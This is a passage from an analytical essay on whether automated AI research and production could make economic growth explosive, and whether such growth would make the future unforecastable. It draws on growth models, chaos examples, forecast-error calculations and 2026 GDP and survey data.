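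This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The same paper lists another estimate by Ho, that the whole development process becomes ten times more efficient each year. Using that figure and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent a point, which 9 percent would exceed. This is weak evidence that the loop already sustains itself, because the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated and research inputs have lately grown faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies have the data that would settle the matter, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, but have published little of it.

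*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that when organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is. A company that measured only its own feedback loop could therefore miss the acceleration.

### Machines that make machines

Growth could also speed up without automated research if machines replaced workers throughout production. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less than the last because people have to operate them. A workshop with ten machinists, for example, has little use for a hundredth lathe. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, this limit would disappear and their number could grow like a population.

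Suppose machines worth $100 produce $50 of goods a year, their owners invest half of that in new machines, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. Adding $25 of machines and losing $5 makes the stock grow by 20 percent a year, and output grows at the same rate with no new ideas. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research too would speed up growth further, but may not be enough to raise it dramatically without automated production.

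At a given level of technology, this growth is fast but exponential. It becomes hyperbolic if the machines also do research. Write output as AK, where K is the stock of machines, and suppose that a fixed share s of output goes into new machines and none wear out. K then grows at the rate sA. If research effort rises in proportion to K, the growth rate of technology rises roughly in proportion to A as well. Solving the two equations together gives, along the explosive path,

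dA/dt = (sλ/(1+β)) × A²

so ε is 1 for any positive λ, however quickly ideas get harder to find. A small λ or a large β only postpones the blow-up date. The software loop needed r to be above 1 because its stock of chips was fixed. Here research effort grows with the economy as well as with technology. The result does assume that people are needed for nothing and that land, energy and minerals never run short.

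In a partly automated economy, several weaker loops can combine. Davidson and colleagues describe a technological loop, in which progress in one research sector helps the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for AI that adds the strengths of the separate channels. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and extra compute and data bought with higher revenue contribute 0.4, the total of 1.1 could sustain an acceleration, though neither could alone.

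Davidson made the case for such a loop in a 2021 report. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises his argument as a change to Kremer's mechanism, with more ideas leading to more AI systems instead of more people. Davidson gave a probability of more than 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive in time for the economy to be growing by 30 percent a year by 2100.

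### When one task holds back the rest

Complete automation is a strong assumption, and the main objection to these models is that some essential work will stay slow. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another.

Take a product that needs two equally important tasks, with σ = 0.5. If x and y are the amounts of each task, output is

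1/(0.5/x + 0.5/y)

When x and y are both 1, output is 1. If machines raise x to 10 while y stays the same, output rises to 1.82. However large x becomes, output never exceeds 2. In the same way, if a report takes half an hour to write and half an hour to check, writing it instantly still leaves half an hour of checking.

The table shows output for other values of σ, with y fixed at 1.

| σ | x = 2 | x = 10 | x = 100 | Upper limit |
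|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | None |

When x doubles, different values of σ give similar results, so we can learn little about σ from today's modest gains from AI. The results differ greatly once x has increased a hundredfold. If σ is below 1, the slow task limits the result, however large x becomes.

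Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this point central to the economics of AI. Thorstad applies their argument to an algorithm with several parts. If engineers can speed up without limit the parts that take up nine-tenths of its running time, but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later called such slow tasks "weak links", in a model where machines gradually take over production and research but growth speeds up only slowly. Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to research in fields from cancer treatment to software. The benefit depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

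Bottlenecks that put a ceiling on output would prevent a blow-up but still allow a burst of growth far above any past rate. If the economy took ten years to reach a ceiling of ten times its current output, it would grow by about 26 percent a year on average.

AI research may have its own bottlenecks, such as compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Suppose a useful experiment must always be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, and the largest run always uses the same share of the company's chips. More efficient software then makes both the experiments and the largest run more powerful, but the company can't run more useful experiments, even with more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion appears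 impossible under these assumptions. The limit is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but the available data aren't enough to tell whether they can.

Another bottleneck can arise inside the software. If a system has two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the computation. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress looks self-sustaining until the part that AI can't improve takes up most of the computation. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

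### Automating the bottlenecks

Machines may take over the slow tasks as well, which would raise the ceiling. In the example with σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1 divided by the share of tasks left to people, so it is 10 when that share is a tenth and 100 when it is a hundredth. If the share halves every year, the ceiling doubles every year, and if the share reaches zero, the ceiling disappears. The future path therefore depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, as well as on σ.

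Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle but say there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress. Davidson and colleagues' finding therefore weakens the claim that bottlenecks must prevent an explosion, but it doesn't show that one will occur.

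In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) try to explain the pace of automation instead of assuming it. In their model, people or machines can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Doing a task produces data about it, which makes machines better at that task and perhaps at similar ones. Workers therefore help train the machines that replace them, as when a driver's journeys provide data for a self-driving car.

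If the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly, as a power of time, for instance to a tenth after ten years and a twentieth after twenty. People keep those tasks because machines, though able to do them, would be more expensive. The ceiling in the example above would then rise by a smaller percentage each year.

Farboodi and colleagues prove, however, that output becomes infinite at a finite date if firms can build more machines. This holds even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Data doesn't wear out, and it both improves existing machines and lets them take on new tasks. William Nordhaus had earlier derived a growth singularity by assuming that capital can easily replace labour across the economy. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, capital need not easily replace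 labour at any given moment, because automation gradually makes it able to.

The proof covers σ below 1, but it assumes that with enough data a machine can do every task. Someone who expects permanent bottlenecks would reject that assumption, for example because customers want a human nurse or the law requires a human judge. In the model, when tasks are poor substitutes, wages rise at first and then stagnate, because firms need every task done and so eventually have a reason to automate them all. When tasks substitute easily for one another, automation can stay partial and wages can keep rising.

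### Software, chips and the whole economy

An explosion in AI software would not necessarily spread to chips or to the rest of the economy. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or control robots that build and run chip factories. Companies will probably automate the software loop first, since it involves no physical work and AI laboratories have all the data on their own methods.

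The feedback loops also differ in speed. Training a new leading model takes about three months. A new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and replace a useful number of older chips, and a new factory takes years to build. An explosion that needed new factories would therefore probably be less sudden than one in software alone.

The slower loops are probably stronger, because chip research has had high returns and doubling the number of robots roughly doubles how many more they can build. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the chance that each loop, once fully automated, could sustain an acceleration by itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also give the chances for combinations of loops.

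| Loop | Chance alone | Chance with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

These are judgements informed by the estimates of r, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They also assume full automation, which for chip production would require robots far better than today's.

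Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. They use effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Software could multiply it by about 10 trillion, chip technology by another million, and chip production on Earth by another 100,000. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one jump in ability as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that relationship continued, the whole software explosion would amount to roughly four such jumps, an enormous but limited change.

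Better AI software might also do little for output at first. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result within minutes, but improve slowly at work whose results are hard to judge. Software could then improve explosively while economic growth hardly changed. Conversely, machines that could build more machines would raise output very quickly even if r in AI research stayed below 1.

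| Model | What explodes | Condition | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human research with a fixed workforce | Nothing. The growth rate of technology falls. | – | Ideas get harder to find |
| Fully automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips (Chan and colleagues, Ord) | Efficiency of AI software | r is above 1 | Compute for experiments, the length of training runs, and physical limits, which eventually push r below 1 |
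| Partly automated AI research (Cunningham and colleagues) | Efficiency of algorithms, perhaps with narrow abilities only | r times the two other numbers is above 1 | Parts that AI can't improve, and low ceilings |
| Automated software and chip design (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) | Effective compute | Doubling research input more than doubles the loops' combined output | Time to refit factories, and physical limits on chips |
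| Automated production without new ideas | Nothing in the strict sense. Output grows at a high constant rate. | Machines do all the work, including making machines | Land, energy and raw materials |
| Automated production and research | Technology and output | With full automation, any positive λ. Otherwise, the loops together must outweigh diminishing returns. | Tasks that people keep, and natural resources |
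| Data-driven automation (Farboodi and colleagues) | Output | Firms can add machines, and data can make machines able to do every task | A fixed stock of machines, or tasks that machines can never do |
| A fixed share of tasks left to people, with σ below 1 | Nothing. Output rises towards a ceiling. | – | The tasks left to people |

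## Whether either claim implies the other

Each of these growth models yields a forecast, even if it is of a growth rate that rises without limit, and a model with a blow-up date yields an unusually specific one. This suggests that explosive growth and an unknowable future are separate. One claim implies another only if the first can never be true while the second is false, so one counterexample in each direction is enough to show that neither claim implies the other. The two could still tend to occur together.

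### Unpredictable without growing

One case of the logistic map repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The biologist Robert May made the map famous in 1976, partly as a model of animal populations, in which x is the population as a share of the largest one possible. Because x always stays between 0 and 1, lasting growth is impossible. Each value determines the next exactly, so chance plays no part.

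If we run the rule from 0.3 and again from 0.300001, the two values after ten steps are 0.0434 and 0.0430. After fifteen they are 0.177 and 0.151, and after twenty they are 0.94 and 0.03. On average, a small error roughly doubles at each step, and twenty doublings turn one millionth into about 1, the full range of x.

Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately extends the forecast by only about twenty steps. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) cites several studies that found the same pattern in computer calculations of the map, where the prediction horizon grows only in proportion to the number of digits the computer keeps. Each extra decimal digit adds about three steps.

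Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can still correctly say that in the long run x is below 0.1 about 20 percent of the time and above 0.9 another 20 percent, whatever the starting point. But these odds are the same for every distant step, so they are the uninformed guess that a forecast would have to beat. An economy could behave like this too, with booms and slumps whose timing nobody can predict, while its average size stays the same for centuries.

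### Fast growth that people could forecast

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. That is about 40 percent a year, more than ten times the growth rate of the world economy. Chips kept roughly that pace from 1971 to 2014, so anyone who had extended the trend would have been about right for four decades, even without being able to name any of the inventions that kept it going.

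One famous success is weak evidence, since people remember the trends that lasted. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore tested the same method on cost data for 53 technologies. They picked a past date, measured the average rate of change over the five years before it, and projected that rate forward without using later data. Repeating this gave more than 6,000 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead.

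They assumed that each year's percentage change in cost is a steady trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. The average squared error should then grow roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of years used to measure the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having measured the trend imperfectly. The actual errors grew in this way, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of one year's shock to resemble the last. Some trends did break, but not so often or so sharply that the method became useless. At the longest horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast.

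Their example is the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980 and stood at 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030 (in 2013 money), a two-in-three chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents, and a 5 percent chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013. That range is wide, but it is still much more useful to an investor than no forecast.

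These trends were fast but exponential, so they don't count as explosive. Farmer and Lafond do mention studies in which computers improved super-exponentially over long periods, and they suggest Moore's law may be an approximation that holds for fifty years or less. Hyperbolic growth has a rising growth rate and can still be predictable. If someone knows X0, g0 and ε exactly, and the equation holds, the formula gives X at every date before t*. Explosive growth therefore doesn't imply unpredictability, and the converse doesn't hold either.

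Nobody knows the constants exactly, though, and on a hyperbola small errors in them matter far more than they do on an exponential.

### How acceleration magnifies errors

On any growth curve, a forecaster who has the timing slightly wrong gets the level wrong by about the growth rate times the timing error. At 3 percent a year, being a year out means a 3 percent error. At 300 percent a year, four days are enough for the same error. On a hyperbola the growth rate at time t is 1/(ε(t* − t)), so close to the blow-up date

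relative error in X ≈ (1/ε) × (error in t*)/(t* − t)

The denominator shrinks to zero as t approaches t*, so any error in the blow-up date, however small, eventually produces an arbitrarily large error in the level.

For exponential growth, the relative error in X is just t times the error in g0, so it rises only in proportion to time. The two cases are easy to compare if the same small error in g0 affects both. An error in g0 shifts t* by the same percentage in the opposite direction. Putting that into the exact formula for X gives

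error on the hyperbola = error on the exponential / (1 − t/t*)

The hyperbolic forecast is twice as inaccurate as the exponential one halfway to the blow-up date, and ten times as inaccurate when nine-tenths of the time has passed.

In the earlier example, ε was 0.5 and growth started at 3 percent. If the starting rate could be anything from 2.8 to 3.2 percent, the forecasts would span the ranges in the table, which are given as multiples of the starting level.

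| Year | Hyperbola | Highest ÷ lowest | Exponential | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 1.12 | 1.8 to 1.9 | 1.08 |
| 40 | 5.2 to 7.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 to 3.6 | 1.17 |
| 60 | 39 to 625 | 16 | 5.4 to 6.8 | 1.27 |
| 62 | 57 to 15,600 | 270 | 5.7 to 7.3 | 1.28 |

For the first twenty years, the choice of model hardly affects the forecast's reliability. By year 60, the hyperbolic forecast is nearly useless for predicting the size of the economy. Six months after the last row, the upper estimate reaches its blow-up date, so the range no longer has an upper limit.

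More accurate data also improves forecasts differently here than in the logistic map, where each extra digit adds a few more steps. On this hyperbola, knowing t* ten times more accurately lets a forecaster follow the curve ten times closer to the blow-up, where X is a hundred times higher. This extends the forecast only slightly in calendar time, because X rises a hundredfold so quickly.

### Dates are easier to forecast than levels

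We can also forecast when X will have risen by some factor M, rather than how high it will be in a given year. That time is t*(1 − M^(−ε)) on the hyperbola and (log M)/g0 on the exponential. The dates below are in years from the start and assume the same uncertainty about the starting rate.

| Rise in X | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 42.7 to 48.8 | 72 to 82 |
| 1,000-fold | 60.5 to 69.2 | 216 to 247 |
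| 1,000,000-fold | 62.4 to 71.4 | 432 to 493 |
| 1,000,000,000-fold | 62.5 to 71.4 | 648 to 740 |

The range of dates for a millionfold rise is nine years wide on the hyperbola and more than sixty on the exponential. This difference slightly overstates how much more predictable the hyperbola is. Its range is narrower mainly because the event comes sooner. As a percentage of the time until the event, both dates are uncertain by about 7 percent either way, because both times are inversely proportional to the starting rate.

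On a hyperbola, unlike an exponential, the date at which X reaches a high level barely depends on the level, so explosive growth makes the date easier to predict than the level. If growth starts at exactly 3 percent, X goes from a thousandfold to a billionfold rise in about two years on the hyperbola, compared with 460 on the exponential. Suppose someone expects AI to transform society at some very high level of capability but has no idea which. Not knowing the level leaves the date uncertain by centuries if growth is exponential, but hardly matters if growth is hyperbolic.

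It does so only if the model holds and ε is right. Changing ε from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 moves the blow-up from 67 years to 83 or 56, a bigger shift than the whole range in the table.

David Roodman's random model of world output gives a more precise date for explosive growth when it starts from recent data. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) first simulated histories from 10,000 BC onwards. One simulated economy exploded by 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 percent range of sixteen years either way.

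That range covers chance and errors in the fitted constants, but not the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. There are signs that it does. Roodman's model predicted faster growth since 1990 than the world economy had.

Population is a more decisive case. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) used data up to 2023 and found a hyperbolic phase, starting around 1700, that pointed to a blow-up in 2030. The 1960 forecast had pointed to 2026. The two dates are only about four years apart, although the fits were made 65 years apart and population left the curve long ago. A stable blow-up date is therefore evidence that a hyperbola describes past growth well, but not that growth will continue to follow it.

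### When progress comes in random steps

The calculations so far treat progress as a smooth curve with uncertain constants. Li and colleagues instead consider a case where the constants are known but AI software improves through separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies software quality, A, by some factor, and the expected wait for the next idea is inversely proportional to A^ε. If every idea doubles A and ε is 0.39, each expected wait is 76 percent as long as the one before. The time until blow-up is the sum of these infinitely many waits.

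Luck does not affect whether this sum is finite. As in the smooth model, a blow-up is certain if the returns ratio r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Luck can still shift the date of the blow-up, by an amount that depends on how much each idea contributes. The table gives all times in months and uses the illustrative numbers from earlier, for which the smooth curve blows up after 16.65 months. The last two columns are for the detection test described below.

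| Effect of each idea on A | Average time to blow-up | 90 percent range | Ideas needed to detect acceleration | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent higher | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10 percent higher | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubled | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Ten times higher | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

The date of the blow-up is nearly certain when ideas are small, because hundreds of short waits average out. If ideas are large, the first few waits make up most of the total, so one slow breakthrough can delay the blow-up by a year. Large ideas also make a very early blow-up more likely. The chance of one within twelve months is 14 percent if each idea doubles A, but practically zero if each raises A by 1 percent.

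As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in calendar time, but Li and colleagues prove that it never shrinks as a share of the time remaining. After each idea, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole, with the same proportions. For ideas that double A, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 percent range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 21 to 71 weeks if doublings currently take ten weeks, and about two to seven weeks if they take one.

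By the same reasoning, a forecaster can always predict about the same number of doublings ahead. Each doubling takes less time than the last, so the forecaster can predict fewer and fewer weeks ahead as the blow-up approaches. This is probably the closest the mathematics of growth comes to Vinge's "opaque wall". But it limits predictions of only one quantity, and the limit exists because ideas arrive at random, whether or not anyone can understand the minds that produce them.

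For anyone preparing a response, the early end of the range is the relevant figure. To have a 95 percent chance of being ready before the blow-up, a measure that takes twelve months must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the illustration, the expected doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so even a measure started then would be too late to meet that standard.

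### An average wait that is infinite

All of this assumes a known ε. If ε might be close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even when a blow-up is certain to happen eventually.

Suppose, for example, that growth starts at 3 percent and ε is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. On the smooth curve the wait is 1/(εg0), so the median wait is 67 years, with a 10 percent chance of more than 333 years and a 1 percent chance of more than 3,333. Waits ten times as long are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range of waits adds the same amount to the average, about 77 years. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the average is infinite.

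Li and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in their random model whenever values of ε just above zero have some real probability. For the smooth curve, they work through an example using a distribution for r that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals (0.73 to 2.1). This distribution gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten.

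The singularity may therefore have no expected date, in the statistical sense of an average. It still has a median date, and the probability of a blow-up within five or ten years is still defined. If forecasters average many possible dates, the result could depend almost entirely on where they cut off the longest waits.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues ask how soon an imaginary observer could tell that growth was accelerating under nearly ideal conditions. The observer sees each idea arrive, knows the initial rate, and knows how strong the acceleration would be if it were real. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer must decide whether the rate has been constant or rising from the start, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case.

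If each idea adds 1 percent to A, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take about 6.6 months on average and leave ten months. If each idea doubles A, nine ideas are enough, but they take 17.3 months on average and leave less than two months. Progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so the observer can prove the acceleration only after most of what people would have wanted to know about has already happened.

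As the signal gets weaker, the number of ideas needed to detect it rises less than proportionally. When ideas are small, an acceleration one-eighth as strong per idea takes only about four times as many ideas to detect. The two hypotheses imply almost the same waits at first, but the difference grows with every idea, so later waits carry much more information than earlier ones.

A real observer would have a harder time. A rough, unproven calculation in the paper suggests that not knowing the initial rate would raise the number of ideas needed by about 60 percent. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough. The test also assumes that the observer decides only once. Repeating it after every new idea would raise false alarms far more often than 5 percent of the time.

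It is also unclear what counts as one idea. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three of them a day later. It isn't obvious whether that is 719 ideas, 372 or far fewer. Li and colleagues cite this release as an example of the gap between what their observer sees and what people can see. They acknowledge that the size of an idea has no direct counterpart in the data. Their model also assumes that every idea is an improvement, that ideas are independent, that ε is constant, and that shortages of chips or data never slow anything down.

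The assumption that breakthroughs are independent seems especially doubtful, since one breakthrough in AI often makes several others possible at once. Such clusters would probably act like larger ideas, which would make both the date and the detection less certain than they appear in the table.

Even a perfect detection of acceleration would not establish that a blow-up will occur, because the growth rule may change at higher levels. Ord still counts a measured ε above zero as some evidence of a blow-up, and he suggests also tracking how ε changes and how far the generation time can fall. If the true ε is near zero, he expects noise in measurements of AI capability to make the future course extremely hard to determine.

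### Which links are logical and which only likely

There is a case for each combination of the two claims.

| | Useful forecasts are possible | Useful forecasts fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth is explosive** | A hyperbola whose constants are known exactly. The formula gives every level up to t*. | Li and colleagues' model with tenfold ideas. The blow-up could come after 7 months or after 57. |
| **Growth is not explosive** | The number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years for decades. | The logistic map. After about twenty steps, an error of one millionth covers the whole range. |

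Neither claim implies the other, since all four combinations are possible. The cases on the right concern particular quantities, and some things about them can still be known, such as the long-run odds in the logistic map. These cases are enough to disprove the implication, but they don't establish the strong claim that nothing important can be forecast.

Some narrower links are logical. If growth is hyperbolic and there is any error in the estimated blow-up date, forecasts of the level must fail close to that date. The equation also yields no forecast for any time after t*. Both results apply only to X. A forecaster who cannot predict the size of the economy can still be sure that nothing in it will travel faster than light.

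The two claims are also in some logical tension. Output is important, so someone who holds the strong unforecastability claim about the world after superhuman AI has no grounds for predicting that output will then grow explosively. Both claims could turn out to be true, but nobody could have good reason to assert both beforehand. The weak unforecastability claim doesn't have this problem.

The link most people have in mind, that explosive growth would make the future unpredictable, is likely but not certain, because it depends on what causes the growth. If growth speeds up because new ideas come faster, Popper's argument applies over shorter periods. At ten times the present pace of discovery, one year would contain as many unforeseen discoveries as a decade does now, so a forecaster who can see about ten years ahead today might see only about one. If the new ideas come from minds greater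 than ours, the argument from superior minds also applies.

But growth can also speed up without much new knowledge. In the earlier example of machines that build more machines, copying alone makes output grow at a high but constant rate, and a forecaster would mainly need to know how fast the machines are built and how fast they wear out. How unpredictable a growth explosion would make the future therefore depends on how much of the growth came from discovery rather than copying.

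Even a likely link from unpredictability to explosive growth is hard to find. Wars, epidemics and political upheavals have often made the future harder to predict, and most of them slowed growth. A forecaster who knew only that the world of 2050 was unpredictable would have very little reason to expect it to be rich.

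## What forecasts and growth figures show in 2026

Explosive growth and unforecastability need separate evidence because neither implies the other. Evidence about explosive growth comes from output statistics and from measures of the AI capabilities that would drive it. We can test unforecastability by comparing dated forecasts with what happened.

### Output is growing at an ordinary pace

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth a full year would bring at the quarter's pace, so output rose about 1.1 percent in those three months. Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The rate was 2.2 percent in the second quarter, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026)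 gives 0.2 percent for the last quarter of 2025. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

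The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, a Chinese news report by 后 (2026), also gives the IMF's figures of 3.5 percent for 2025 and 3.4 percent for 2027.

Writers on explosive growth often use 30 percent a year as the threshold. World growth is about a tenth of that, and growth in America's strong third quarter was about a seventh.

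These figures show no explosion in output so far, but they are little help in judging whether one is coming. In the earlier worked example, where growth starts at 3 percent and output becomes infinite after 67 years, the growth rate after three years is still only 3.14 percent. Recent swings in American growth between quarters are about thirty times larger than that rise of 0.14 percentage points.

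AI spending also adds to output whether or not AI makes anyone more productive, because a new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it. Econbrowser notes that American companies import much of the equipment, so the net contribution to output is smaller than the spending. The IMF says that AI investment has so far boosted demand, and that it remains to be seen whether productivity growth will turn this into a boost to supply.

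### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like before growth explodes. His model has a fixed number of workers and a stock of rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If this capital replaces workers easily enough (σ above 1), its share of income grows. Growth then speeds up because the economy can produce more capital but not more workers.

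In Nordhaus's simulation, σ is 1.25, capital improves by 10 percent a year, and growth takes off after about 70 years. His threshold for a singularity is growth of 20 percent a year, which the simulated economy passes at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. This is a Type I explosion, as defined earlier.

Nordhaus checked American data up to about 2015 for six signs suggested by the model. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of them and several others in a tracker updated monthly.

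| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous. It is close to 1. | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No. It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would reach 80 percent only around 2100, give or take 20 years. | Strong evidence |
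| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | No. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960. | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but it would take more than a century to dominate. | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No. Industries that use computers showed no broad surge. | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

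Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Eleven years later, the Stanford researchers see "no decisive evidence" of a transformation either. Of their twelve indicators, two give strong evidence, four give mild evidence, and six are neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Since an earlier edition of the tracker, only the rating for real interest rates has changed, from neutral to mild. Interest rates should rise before a growth explosion because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save.

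The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound, because an indicator can earn one just by continuing an old rise. To rate an indicator, the researchers fit a trend to its history up to 2019 and simulate what would have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010. They call the evidence strong if the actual value is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations. The tracker describes both capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets as continuing earlier rises. Nordhaus had already found that capital's share was rising before 2015, when AI played almost no part in the economy.

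Nordhaus's fourth test may also have been poor. The Stanford researchers point out that if machines came to drive growth, each machine would eventually produce more, so capital would fall relative to output. Nordhaus's own equations imply the same once machines do nearly all the work, unless a better machine counts as more capital. The negative result on that test is therefore weak evidence. His second test is more persuasive because productivity growth has to rise in any version of the explosive-growth story, and it hasn't clearly done so yet.

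### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. Participants forecast average annual growth in the United States for two five-year periods, once based on their own view of AI and once assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts.

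| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the highest of these figures is less than a fifth of the 30 percent threshold. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. They gave a 61 percent chance to either that scenario or a moderate one, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. So most of them expected both large advances in AI and ordinary growth.

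Their most common reason was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, adds that some economists doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. This is a sensible starting point, but the same reasoning in 1700 would have made industrial growth rates seem just as unlikely.

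The survey provides little information about how likely participants thought explosive growth was, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the answers. Growth of 11 percent and growth of 30 percent therefore look the same in the pooled results. Under rapid progress, the top tenth of the AI experts' pooled distribution reaches that cap, and some experts gave figures well above it.

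Published estimates also differ widely. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI becomes able to broadly replace human labour.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely each is. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

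That 15 percent is more than four times what economists in the survey expected under rapid progress, although AI in the survey's scenario is at least as capable. The figures differ because Korinek and colleagues assume firms use AI for the work, whereas the survey specified only what AI could do. Karger and colleagues likewise found that their experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

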